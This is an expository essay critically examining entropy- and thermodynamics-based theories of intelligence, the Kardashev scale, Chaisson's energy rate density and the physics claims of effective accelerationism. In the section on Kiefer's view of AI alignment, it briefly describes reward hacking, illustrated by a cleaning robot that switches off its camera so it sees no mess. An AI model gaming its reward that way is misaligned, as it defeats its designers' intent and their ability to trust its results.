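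Kiefer, who is sympathetic to all these theories, finds it implausible that animals search infinitely far into the future. He thinks living things help maximise entropy without having to calculate it.

### Low surprise and open options in one animal

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle seems to point the other way. It describes living things as keeping their surprise low, where surprise means the improbability of what they sense, given an internal model of how things normally are. Because exact surprise is hard to compute, they are thought to reduce an upper limit on it, called variational free energy. This is a statistical quantity, and equating it with the physical free energy in a battery takes a further assumption, which Kiefer accepts.

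Suppose a fox's model predicts a body temperature of 38.5°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A temperature of 36.5°C is then about 3,000 times less probable than 38.5°C. The fox can reduce its surprise by shivering or finding shelter.

The same fox can keep its body predictable and its options open, because these involve different variables. Its temperature and blood sugar have low entropy because they stay within narrow ranges, while the range of places it can reach and prey it can hunt gives those variables high entropy. Its stable body makes these options possible, since a fox with hypothermia cannot travel far.

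The formulas are more similar than they look. Free energy is an energy term minus an entropy term, so reducing it means raising entropy as far as the energy term allows. Kiefer therefore describes one form of Friston's theory as empowerment with an added preference for certain states.

Keeping options open and avoiding surprise can still conflict in the short term. In a snowstorm, a fox that stays in its den has few options but a steady temperature. Over a long enough horizon, staying in the den also keeps more options open, because a frozen fox has none. A fox that only avoided surprise might never leave the den, except that starvation is also surprising under its model. Either theory can fit nearly anything the fox does if the horizon or model is chosen to suit, as with Lotka's unspecified constraints.

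### Grounding the values of AI in entropy

Kiefer applies these theories to AI. He calls an AI's alignment "deep" if it shares human values because it really values things, rather than merely behaving as though it did. He holds that motivation in living things is fundamentally the maximisation of entropy, constrained by an organism's structure and needs.

Kiefer thinks digital computers cannot have such motivation. Random fluctuations in a brain help produce its thoughts and choices, whereas a digital chip must suppress them to work. A program can imitate chance with a random number generator, but the generator also follows fixed rules. An agent written in such a program can revise its goals only for reasons that come from its existing goals. He thinks this makes it prone to reward hacking, in which an AI maximises its score in a way its designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot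 turns off its camera so that it sees no mess. He concludes that real values require hardware in which physical noise is directly part of the reasoning.

The weak point in Kiefer's argument is the step from noise to values. If engineers gave the cleaning robot a chip that drew its random numbers from heat fluctuations, and those numbers had the same statistics as before, the robot would turn off its camera just as often. Kiefer considers this change only a start and wants noise to pervade the whole system. But he does not show how more noise would make the robot care about a clean floor. He also acknowledges that people, whose brains are noisy, hack their own rewards with addictive drugs.

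He also concedes that by his account "plankton are deeply aligned with human beings", so entropic motivation would be at most a necessary condition for the alignment people want. Two agents can both try to keep possibilities open and still want different things. For example, two drivers who both want to keep every parking space free for later use will get in each other's way.

### Intelligence as work per unit of information

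Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, looks for a physical measure of intelligence in efficiency instead of open futures. It defines intelligence as

χ = W / I,

where W is the work that an agent causes in the world and I is the information it irreversibly processes, for instance by erasing a memory. The unit of information is the nat, about 1.44 bits. By Landauer's principle, erasing one nat at 300 K releases at least 4 × 10^−21 joules of heat.

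If two controllers both lift a 100-kilogram load by a metre, and one erases a million nats of information while the other erases a billion, the first is a thousand times as intelligent by this measure. Producing more entropy inside the controller for the same result lowers the score. The measure also excludes anything that would have happened without the agent, so a person who watches a landslide scores zero.

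However, the basic version of W counts all the dissipation the agent sets off. Someone who drops a match on a tonne of dry timber releases about 16 billion joules, and would score far higher than a carpenter who spends a month making the same timber into tables. Fagan therefore adds a second version that counts only work towards a goal. This ranks the carpenter above the arsonist if the goal is to have tables, but the goal has to come from outside the theory.

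## Energy use as a measure of progress, from Kardashev in 1964 to orbital data centres

An agent scores higher on Fagan's measure by doing more with less. The better-known Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use, regardless of what they do with it. The scale began as an aid to finding radio signals, and effective accelerationists later adopted it as a measure of progress.

### What the Kardashev scale was for

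In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked whether radio telescopes on Earth could detect a broadcast from another civilisation. A transmitter broadcasting in all directions spreads its power thinly, so he estimated how much power a civilisation might have. According to Time's *Space*, an early press report, he suspected that two puzzling radio sources, CTA-21 and CTA-102, came from "supercivilizations". Both turned out to be natural objects powered by black holes.

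| Type | Kardashev's description | Power | Score on the later decimal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to the Earth's in 1964 | 4 × 10^12 W | 0.66 |
| II | Harnesses the energy its own star radiates | 4 × 10^26 W | 2.06 |
| III | Commands energy on the scale of its galaxy | 4 × 10^37 W | 3.16 |

Type II and III civilisations would broadcast, and a Type I civilisation like ours would listen. Ćirković (2016) likewise describes the scale as a practical way to classify search targets by their effect on their surroundings.

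Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, traces how later writers changed the meaning of Kardashev's scale. In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan added decimals and put Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, though he still meant power for interstellar communication. The physicist Michio Kaku later described a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the sunlight reaching its planet and can perhaps control the weather and earthquakes, which is not how Kardashev described it. By Kardashev's definition, humanity passed Type I decades ago and now uses nearly five times the power he specified.

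Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses the modern formula

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10,

where P is power in watts. World energy use averaged 1.9 × 10^13 watts in 2025, which gives a score of 0.73. That sounds like nearly three quarters of the way to Type 1.0, but because the scale is logarithmic, humanity would have to use more than 500 times as much energy to get there.

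Kardashev had a good reason to rank civilisations by power, because power determines how far away a transmitter can be detected. But a more powerful civilisation is not necessarily a better or wiser one.

Kardashev's scale fits easily into theories about entropy because nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. If two civilisations release heat at the same temperature, the one that uses more power produces more entropy.

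### Chaisson's energy rate density

The Sun produces more power than any living thing, but the American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson thought a flower was plainly more complex than a star. He therefore divided power by mass to compare how complex things are. He calls the result energy rate density in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015).

The table combines his figures with rough calculations for the brain, the server, the toaster and the bare chip. His figure for plants comes from *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), and his figures for the desktop computer and Titan, a US government supercomputer, come from *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014).

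| System | Power and mass | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4 × 10^26 W, 2 × 10^30 kg | 0.0002 |
| Most energetic plants | – | about 1 |
| Human body | 136 W, 65 kg | 2 |
| Human brain | 20 W, 1.4 kg | 14 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 250 W, 13 kg | 19 |
| Titan supercomputer | 8.2 MW, up to 200 tonnes | at least 41 |
| Human society | 19 TW, 7.3 billion people | 50 |
| Server with eight AI chips | 10 kW, 130 kg | 77 |
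| Toaster | 1,000 W, 2 kg | 500 |
| Bare AI chip | 700 W, 1.5 g | 470,000 |

A bare chip therefore scores more than 30,000 times as high as a brain. But the chip would quickly overheat without its cooling equipment, and the server that holds it scores only about five times as high as the brain. A brain cannot work alone either, and the whole body uses only 2 watts per kilogram. Chaisson's figure for society has the same weakness, because it divides all the energy people use by little more than the weight of their bodies. Including everything people have built, which weighs roughly 30 trillion tonnes, lowers society's score to about 0.0006 watts per kilogram, only three times the Sun's.

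Even if everyone agreed on what to weigh, the measure would give higher scores to things that produce more heat. If two chips of the same weight do the same calculation and one needs half the power, the more efficient chip gets half the score. Chaisson explains that each transistor came to use less power over time, but computers still scored higher because engineers packed the transistors more tightly. *Free Energy Rate Density and Self-organization in Complex Systems* (2015) applies the idea to Intel processors by dividing their maximum power by their area, which measures how hard they are to cool. A chip scores higher than a brain, but so does a toaster, so the higher score is not evidence of intelligence. A defender could compare only things of the same kind, but then chips could not be ranked against brains.

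The trend in living things is also doubtful. *Life's Energy and Information* re-examines Chaisson's estimates and finds no evidence of a systematic, large-scale change in energy use per kilogram over biological evolution. England's figures for *E. coli* imply that a dividing bacterium, which weighs about a trillionth of a gram, gives off more than 1,000 watts per kilogram, about 80 times as much as a human brain.

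Chaisson draws more modest conclusions than many people who might use his numbers. He sees no purpose or plan in the data, and no principle of maximum or minimum entropy. Chaisson (2013) also declines to predict the future from these trends, because he considers evolution unpredictable.

### Were brains selected to produce entropy?

In *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life*, Sawada and Toma (2026), of Tohoku University in Japan, argue that nature selected the human brain because it increased the entropy people produce outside their bodies, for example with fires, factories and vehicles. They call this entropy production "the goal of nature" and describe technology as merely its medium.

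Their evidence is that brains began to grow quickly about 2.5 million years ago, roughly when human ancestors started using tools and, later, fire. Brain volume rose from about 460 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus africanus* to about 950 in *Homo erectus* a million years ago. Sawada and Toma model this with two equations, in which N is brain volume and S is the size of a cooperating group:

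dN/dt = CNS − γN,

dS/dt = BN − μS.

In the model, group size and brain size each make the other grow, and both shrink without that support. C, γ, B and μ are constants. Sawada and Toma then set each person's external entropy production equal to a constant A times S.

Entropy production doesn't appear in either of the first two equations. Brains and groups would grow just the same if A were zero, meaning that people produced no entropy outside their bodies. The model therefore cannot show that nature selected brains for producing entropy. It describes brains and cooperation reinforcing each other, which natural selection could explain if cooperation helped people survive.

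The model also fits the fossil record poorly. Sawada and Toma start with a chance increase of 10 cubic centimetres and estimate that it grows exponentially at a rate of 20 per million years. At that rate, brains would gain more than 1,400 cubic centimetres within 250,000 years, but the fossils they cite show a gain of about 1,100 over 2.5 million years. They apply the rate only to the start of the process, but the terms they leave out would make the growth even faster.

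They also say that people produce over 2,000 times as much entropy outside their bodies as inside them. Sawada, Daigaku and Toma had introduced this comparison in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life* in 2025, using a figure of 4 million joules a year for the energy a person uses internally. That is less than half the energy in one day's food. Chaisson's figures for food and world energy use give a ratio of about 20.

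### Can people control how much energy they use?

In a 2014 chapter on technology and maximum entropy production, the American geologist Peter Haff suggested that attempts to limit energy use may be futile if technology exists to produce entropy. He argued that such a principle should make people sceptical that treaties and regulations could restrain fossil fuel use for long. He wrote that an "increasing rate of energy use is not something humans can ultimately control".

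In *Beyond fatalism*, the philosophers Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) call this "accelerationist fatalism". They begin their reply with Swenson's own illustration of his law, a house in winter that loses heat faster once a window is open. They point out that the temperature difference doesn't open the window, and that people design houses to keep heat in. Swenson's law concerns the paths available to a system, but it doesn't explain how new paths arise or why people close some of them.

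Merlo and Barandiaran also argue that a maximum does not imply that energy use must keep rising, because it is a level at which a system settles under its constraints, as in the two-box climate model. Laws and treaties, which Haff treats as weak resistance to a physical tendency, could equally be among those constraints.

In their most ambitious argument, Merlo and Barandiaran treat human society as part of the Earth. Over geological time, living things have added oxygen to the air and carbon compounds to the ground, creating a chemical gradient that supports complex life. Burning fossil fuels reduces that gradient, so they think it disrupts life's development. They say solar power and reforestation could instead increase the free energy available to living things.

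This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that burning more fuel continues evolution. But it relies partly on Kleidon's idea that the whole planet has a thermodynamically optimal state. It is no clearer why people should pursue that optimum than why they should maximise entropy. Merlo and Barandiaran accept that thermodynamics alone cannot determine which ways of dissipating energy are better.

Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, finds that world energy use rose from 4.95 terawatts in 1965 to 20.16 in 2024. It fell in a few years, such as 2009 and 2020, but a financial crisis and a pandemic caused those falls, so they are not evidence that deliberate limits work. A straight line fits the whole period as well as steady growth of 2% a year does, so the historical record does not show which pattern will continue. Humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output around the year 3550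 at the 2% growth rate, but would take 1.6 quadrillion years to do so on the straight line.

Steady growth could not last nearly that long on Earth. After about 440 years of growth at 2% a year, human energy use would equal all the sunlight the planet absorbs, and the waste heat would make the surface uninhabitable.

### Orbital data centres and the trouble with watts

To get around the planet's limits, Elon Musk's company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission in 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Musk called this "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to Prisco's CNN article *Elon Musk's plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*.

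A million satellites using 100 kilowatts each would use 100 gigawatts, only about one part in four million billion of the Sun's output, and would raise humanity's score on the Kardashev scale by about 0.0002. The astronomer Jason Wright told Prisco that the plan is technically a step towards Type II, but that capturing all the Sun's power would take more material than the asteroid belt contains. He considers that goal neither realistic nor desirable.

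The planetary physicist Philip Metzger, formerly of NASA, is more sympathetic to moving industry into space. He argues that using all of a planet's energy would destroy it, and that orbital data centres could address public concern about how much power and water data centres use on Earth. These are practical reasons that can be weighed against the cost of a million satellites without using the Kardashev scale.

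Gurovich objects that the scale gives the same rating to a civilisation that wastes its energy and one that uses it for sophisticated computation. If SpaceX filled its satellites with electric heaters instead of computers, the satellites would raise humanity's score by the same amount.

Gurovich instead divides the world's energy production by the number of hashes the Bitcoin network computes per second. A hash here is one attempt at the numerical puzzle that secures the currency. In 2024 the result was about 3 × 10^−8 joules per hash, and a lower number counts as progress. But if Bitcoin miners switched on twice as many machines, humanity would appear nearly twice as advanced. The measure also leaves out all the computation done by AI. Gurovich acknowledges that choosing Bitcoin is a modelling decision and that other measures of computing would give different results.

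Gurses proposes a broader measure, which is the number of operations a civilisation could perform each second if it devoted all its power to them. An operation sets one two-valued feature of matter, such as a bit in a computer, to a chosen value:

operations per second = power / energy per operation.

On this measure, halving the energy per operation counts as much as doubling the power. The energy needed for a logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950, which has no direct effect on a Kardashev score. But the measure still covers only capacity, not what people achieve with it. A computer that overwrites the same bit all day scores the same as one that uses an equal number of operations to design a medicine.

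### How much entropy a data centre produces

AI's contribution to the planet's entropy production is tiny. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computing equipment in the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, could draw about 946 megawatts. Almost all of that becomes heat. At 300 K, it produces entropy at

946 million / 300 ≈ 3.2 million watts per kelvin.

The satellite estimate of 1.25 watts per kelvin per square metre gives about 640 trillion watts per kelvin for the whole Earth. The table compares this with several uses of energy, assuming the heat from each ends up at 300 K. The power given for the world's data centres is Gurses's average for 2025.

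| Use of energy | Power | Entropy production | Share of Earth's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 3.2 MW/K | 1 part in 200 million |
| All data centres | 55 GW | 180 MW/K | 1 part in 3.5 million |
| All human energy use | 19 TW | 63 GW/K | 1 part in 10,000 |
| Life powered by photosynthesis | 220 TW | 730 GW/K | 1 part in 900 |

Even these shares can exaggerate how much a data centre adds if it runs on sunlight, because most of that light would have become heat in the ground anyway. Suppose solar panels in a desert convert to electricity 20% of the sunlight that reaches them, which averages 240 watts per square metre. Running Colossus 2 would take about 20 square kilometres of panels. If the panels were as dark as the sand, total entropy production would hardly change, because the same energy would end up as heat at about the same temperature.

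Real panels are usually darker than sand. If they absorb 90% of the sunlight and the sand absorbed 65%, the extra absorption adds about 3.7 million watts per kelvin. Painting the sand as dark as the panels would add the same amount, even with no computers there.

Fossil fuel is different because its energy would otherwise have stayed underground. A 50%-efficient gas power station would burn fuel at a rate of about 1,900 megawatts to run the same data centre. That would add roughly 6 million watts per kelvin to the Earth's entropy production, or one part in 100 million of the total.

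Orbital data centres would also produce entropy that would not otherwise be produced, at least for a long time, because most of the sunlight they absorbed would have missed the Earth and travelled on through space. If Musk's million satellites used 100 gigawatts and their panels were 25% efficient, they would absorb 400 gigawatts of sunlight and produce entropy at about 1.3 billion watts per kelvin. That is two millionths of the Earth's total entropy production.

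## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism, from 2022

Effective accelerationists argue that AI continues a process that physics has favoured since before life began, and that people should therefore speed it up. The heat from data centres is a tiny part of the Earth's entropy budget, but their argument does not depend on how much entropy AI produces now.

### The founders

The movement's best-known author is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. On Twitter he called himself Beff Jezos, partly so that readers would take him for an Amazon employee. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates his announcement of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to May 2022. The name made fun of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people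 who fear that AI could kill everyone. Verdon says the group "decided to troll them a bit", according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), notes on an online discussion.

The thermodynamic argument comes from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote in 2022 with another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, after long conversations on Twitter. The Notes describe themselves as quickly put together. Verdon wrote them in his last two weeks of holiday before starting Extropic, a company that designs chips that use random fluctuations in their own circuits to run AI. By December 2023, journalists had revealed his identity and Extropic had raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023).

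Verdon therefore stands to gain if governments don't regulate AI, and if investors come to think that AI's future lies in thermodynamics. He admits to a bias about the second in Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast interview from July 2026. These interests are a good reason to check his physics, though they don't make it wrong.

### The argument in eight steps

The Notes are a list of loosely connected points. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

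| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driven matter rearranges itself to extract energy and "utility" from its surroundings, which helps it to last and to copy itself. | Cited physics |
| 2 | The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. | Cited physics |
| 3 | Evolution is a special case of this, since more copies use up free energy faster. | Analogy, presented as physics |
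| 4 | Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, because it finds patterns that help living things get resources. | Analogy |
| 5 | Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence. | Analogy |
| 6 | Varied, competitive markets find and use resources better than central control does. | Economic claim |
| 7 | AI can carry intelligence beyond biology and beyond the Earth, and higher forms of intelligence will tend to win. | Analogy, used as a forecast |
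| 8 | People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. | Value |

Only the first two steps cite England's work. The next three extend it by likening larger and larger things to driven matter, so they cannot be stronger than the first two.

### What England's papers support

Verdon added the word "utility" in step 1. But emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything* objects that England's theory is not about utility. England's equations contain energies, heat and probabilities, but nothing that distinguishes a useful arrangement of atoms from a useless one.

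The claim that driven matter adapts in order to preserve and copy itself is also new. England came closest to it in the 2014 preprint, where Perunov and colleagues wrote that driven matter becomes better adapted over time, but they stressed that this required neither self-copying nor natural selection. They meant that a structure comes to match the force that formed it, and such a structure may be as short-lived as their resonating wine glass.

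Step 2 contains a more serious mistake. The word "exponentially" comes from Crooks's relation, in which the odds of a process relative to its exact reverse grow exponentially with the heat released. The Notes wrongly apply this relation to the odds of one future relative to a different one.

England's full equation includes both the heat released in reaching a future and how hard that future is to reverse. Suppose someone is about to switch off a one-watt, battery-powered night light. Leaving it on for another second would release one more joule of heat, or about 2.4 × 10^20 kT. If heat alone decided between futures, leaving the light on would be more likely by a factor with about 10^20 digits, so nobody would ever switch it off. But the extra second is also harder to undo by a similarly enormous factor, because the heat would have to flow back and recharge the battery. The two effects almost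 cancel, so whether the light goes off depends on what the person wants.

England was more careful. The abstract of *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015) proposes a mechanism that "may be applicable" to many driven systems. The 2022 Notes presented that mechanism as a preference of the universe. Emptywheel mainly objects to this kind of language. "The universe favours" is a metaphor for what some equations imply, and it isn't safe to draw further conclusions from the metaphor instead of the equations.

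Step 3 does not fit England's work on replication any better. The Notes call it thermodynamically "more optimal" to have more entities that turn free energy into entropy faster. England derived only the minimum heat that making each copy must release. By the standard in the Notes, a bacterium that gave off twice as much heat as another but divided at the same rate would be better.

A supporter could use the preprint to help defend step 5. Perunov and colleagues point out that, to a physicist, whales, algal blooms and bits of DNA are different ways of clumping together the same building blocks. If the boundary around a whale is somewhat arbitrary, perhaps a company can count as driven matter too. But then so can a ministry, a cartel or a planned economy, and the physics gives no reason to prefer capitalism to any of them.

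The Notes also claim that consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough, and that intelligent machines without it would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". England's equation has no term for consciousness, so it cannot support this. Even the Turing Church, which agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, suspects that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics.

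### Entropy or utility?

Near the beginning, the Notes say the universe favours matter that captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Near the end, they say it favours civilisations that find free energy and convert it "to utility at grander and grander scales".

Maximising entropy and maximising utility are different aims. Suppose an oil field's waste gas releases 10 megawatts when burned. The operator can flare it or use it to generate electricity for a hospital. If all the heat ends up in air at 300 K, both choices produce entropy at about 33,000 watts per kelvin, so an entropy maximiser has no reason to build the generator. Someone who wants utility does, but has to explain what utility is and who receives it, and neither answer can be derived from thermodynamics.

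The "entropy" wording connects the argument to the second law, and the "utility" wording makes its conclusion attractive. Verdon could link the two by showing that futures with more entropy production also contain more of what people value, but the Notes contain no such argument.

The meaning of "equilibrium" shifts in a similar way. The Notes warn that keeping civilisation in "a static equilibrium" would lead to catastrophe. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes the same argument more bluntly. It calls the growth of computation a physical imperative, equates static equilibrium with death, and concludes that halting growth would contradict the nature of life. An organism at thermodynamic equilibrium is dead, but an adult who weighs the same at 50 as at 30 is close to a steady state, which is far from equilibrium. A civilisation that used the same amount of energy every year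 would also be far from equilibrium. The second law would not make it stagnate, though other things might.

### Fisher's theorem and free markets

The Notes defend markets with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published in 1930. In their paraphrase, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The Notes conclude that regulation slows progress by suppressing variance.

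The simplest case is easy to derive. Suppose that type i makes up a share p_i of a population, that each member leaves w_i offspring, and that offspring are exactly like their parents. If the average number of offspring is w̄, then type i's share in the next generation is p_i w_i/w̄. The average therefore changes by

Σ p_i w_i²/w̄ − w̄ = (variance of w)/w̄.

If half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, a quarter are the slow type and three quarters are the fast type, so the average rises to 2.5, as the formula predicts.

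Selection raises the average only if offspring resemble their parents. If the fast bacteria were fast only because they had landed on a richer patch of food, their descendants elsewhere would do no better than the rest, and the average would stay at 2 despite the same variance. Fisher's theorem therefore counts only the variance in fitness that comes from inherited genes. It also covers only the change caused by selection, so a worsening environment can cancel the gain.

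A restaurant may thrive because someone built a stadium across the road, and opening a second branch with the same menu will not reproduce that advantage. Firms pass on methods when they expand or when rivals copy them, so the comparison with inheritance has some basis. But to apply the theorem, an economist would have to measure how much of the variation between firms gets passed on.

More variance is not always an improvement either. Suppose every bacterium leaves two descendants, and a mutation then makes half of the bacteria sterile. The variance in the number of descendants rises from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 2 to 1. In one generation, selection raises the average by 1, in line with the formula, but this only returns it to 2.

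Fitness in Fisher's theorem also means only the number of descendants. The nearest equivalent for a firm is growth, and a firm can grow by hiding the dangers of its product. A law against hiding them changes which firms grow, and may leave plenty of variety among the honest ones. Fisher's mathematics does not distinguish between pressure from customers and pressure from regulators.

Verdon has a better argument for markets that doesn't depend on Fisher or thermodynamics. The Notes argue that officials see only part of an economy, rely on simple models of it, and can do great damage if they are corrupt. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument that some knowledge is impossible for a central planner to gather. In the 2026 interview, Verdon compares a market to many walkers exploring a landscape, each of whom may find something that a single planner would miss.

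Hsu replied on behalf of Verdon's opponents that they would accept as much variety as possible, provided that the risk of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because the rare events that planners want to prevent include the breakthroughs. His answer is too hasty, since drug regulators let companies test thousands of compounds and still stop the poisonous ones, though they surely delay some good medicines too. Variety protects a population because when one variant fails, the others survive. Verdon's opponents fear a failure that nobody would survive, and his case for variance does not address it.

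### What the movement took from Nick Land

The idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and a footnote in the Notes credits him. The Notes also use his phrase "technocapital singularity" for the end point of the process. The phrase goes back to "Meltdown", his talk at a 1994 conference described in *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

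Land wanted something very different from this process. The philosopher Vincent Lê, who has written a book on him, argues in the Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) that Land always aimed to attack "human narcissism", the habit of treating people as the centre of reality. Around 1988, Land thought a revolution against capitalism would do this best. By 1993, he had decided capitalism would do it better, because its technology seemed likely to produce a superintelligence that would make human thought look small and accidental.

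The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, not Land, coined the term "accelerationism" in 2010 for thinkers who hoped to make capitalism more extreme. White supremacist terrorists have since adopted it for a separate doctrine of provoking social collapse. In a passage that Science and Culture quotes, Lê says that Land finds the prospect of a future without humans joyous and thinks people can contribute only by getting out of the way.

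Verdon asks much more of people than that. He wants them to start companies, write code and argue about policy, and he thinks civilisation will flourish as a result. But his view of human survival falls somewhere between Land's and that of the movement's more conventional supporters. The Notes profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to leave it behind to reach the stars. They call this outlook post-humanist, and compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

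Land's argument also does not depend on England's physics. His conclusion rests on what he thinks capitalism and machine intelligence will do to human self-importance, so it would not be affected if steps 1 and 2 failed. But his conclusion would not help Verdon, because Land gives no reason to think the result is good for anyone.

### From Twitter to Washington

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape, brought the movement a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that he lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. But Lê quotes Andreessen as writing that the "techno-capital machine" "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is, whereas Land had welcomed the same machine because he thought it would not work for humans.

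Andreessen also claims in his manifesto that more technology can solve any problem, whether nature or earlier technology caused it. This claim is about benefits to people, so evidence about medicine, poverty or pollution can support or undermine it, but dissipative adaptation is irrelevant to it. Someone can therefore agree with Andreessen about faster growth and reject the first five steps of the Notes.

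Other supporters included Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc, which favours technologies that help people defend themselves. According to Lê, technology figures aligned with e/acc backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election with donations and many memes. Verdon considers the administration's AI policy good so far, and said in the 2026 interview that his side had won the argument over regulation, "at least for now".

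He also explained that Beff Jezos was partly a character. He had noticed that Twitter rewarded extreme positions, so he took the one furthest from the prevailing worry about AI in order to pull opinion towards the middle. This may partly explain why his posts sound so confident, but he still defends the physics under his own name.

### Verdon's restatement in 2026

In the interview with Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, Verdon presents e/acc as a theory of what is good, based on physics. He now starts from persistence, and does not mention England or dissipative adaptation. He argues that the things that last are those that capture free energy and predict their surroundings well enough to avoid harmful surprises, so they tend to become more intelligent. He takes much of this from Friston, and plans to write papers with researchers from Friston's group.

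He measures progress by the free energy that a civilisation captures and uses for its own upkeep and growth, which he equates with its position on the Kardashev scale. He prefers this measure to pleasure and pain, which he regards as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. When critics ask why he would risk so much suffering, he replies that suffering is not objective "from a physics standpoint". He advises young people to find the action open to them that would move civilisation furthest up the scale.

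The change of foundation avoids the errors about England's equation but creates a new problem, because something can last a long time without capturing much energy. Some bristlecone pines have lived for more than 4,800 years on dry, cold mountainsides where they grow extremely slowly, while a field of maize captures far more energy per square metre and is dead by winter. Verdon could say that he means the persistence of a whole lineage or civilisation, but whether growth or thrift makes those last longer also depends on their surroundings, as Lotka found. Like Kiefer, Verdon also has to equate Friston's statistical free energy with physical free energy.

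Verdon's claims for his own company, Extropic, show how far his aim has moved from entropy. He says that it could provide 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt. If so, a computing cluster that now draws a megawatt could do the same work on 100 watts, and its entropy production would fall from about 3,300 watts per kelvin to 0.33. Judged by entropy production, such a chip would be a step backwards unless people responded by running at least 10,000 times as much computation. Verdon calls the total intelligence of a civilisation, which is its watts multiplied by its intelligence per watt, "the ultimate good". This is a clearer goal than the one in the Notes, and it rewards efficiency, which the Kardashev scale does not. But intelligence has no physical unit, so he cannot calculate the total, and the second law does not make a high total more likely.

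He also calls progress inevitable and ties it to a "generalized second law". Later in the conversation, he imagines a world government suppressing AI on Earth, which then enters a dark age and eventually fails to stop an asteroid. This scenario is compatible with inevitable progress only if the progress can happen elsewhere, on other planets or in other civilisations. His slogan "accelerate or die" fits that reading, since it allows for a society that declines to accelerate and disappears.

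He says that he once wanted no central control at all, but now thinks some balance is necessary. He reasons that because so little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should send down only a few simple instructions, much as a central bank sets an interest rate. He still opposes any regulation of AI for now. He wants individuals to own powerful AI, and argues that the greatest danger is one company or country pulling far ahead of everyone else.

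## What the entropy principles can and cannot predict about AI

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee known online as roon told Verdon that physics does not support his forecast. Verdon and people who share his outlook forecast that energy use will keep rising, that more intelligent systems will spread, that AI without consciousness will lose out, that AI will replace people or merge with them, and that nobody can stop any of this.

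Physics limits all of these futures, because every civilisation needs free energy and gives off waste heat. But those limits allow very different outcomes. Suppose two planets each use 20 terawatts and release the heat at 300 K, so each produces entropy at about 67 billion watts per kelvin. On one, billions of people use the power to live long and happy lives. The other is uninhabited, and all its power goes to electric heaters that the last inhabitants left on. The two planets rank equally under a principle that favours the fastest entropy production, so anyone who expects the first outcome needs a reason from outside thermodynamics.

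### Will energy use keep rising?

This forecast has the closest connection to physics. Its supporters appeal to Swenson's law or the maximum entropy production principle, as Haff did when he argued that people cannot ultimately control how much energy they use. They must also assume that the principle applies to economies, that untapped energy remains, and that people will find it worth tapping.

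World energy use has roughly quadrupled since 1965, which fits the forecast. But population and income also grew, and they explain the rise without a new law. Energy use can also fall in individual countries. Britain uses about a quarter less energy than in 2000 although its economy has grown, partly because it now imports goods that other countries use energy to make.

AI complicates the forecast because engineers keep finding ways to get the same answer with less computing. Landauer's limit gives the least heat that erasing information can release. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one of them, whichever it was in before. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much, so the computer must release at least

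heat per erased bit = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 300 K.

Real computers release far more heat than this minimum. An AI chip that uses 700 watts to do 10^15 arithmetic operations a second uses 7 × 10^−13 joules for each, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the gap is smaller than that, but engineers could still reduce the heat a lot. A computer that never erased anything would have no such minimum.

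We also cannot infer from Landauer's limit how much energy an advanced AI would want. In the online discussion of *The Dark Planet*, one participant suggests that a superintelligence might compute in the cold outer part of a solar system, where erasing a bit takes less energy, and give off so little heat that it would look like dead rock. Another replies that far less energy would be available there.

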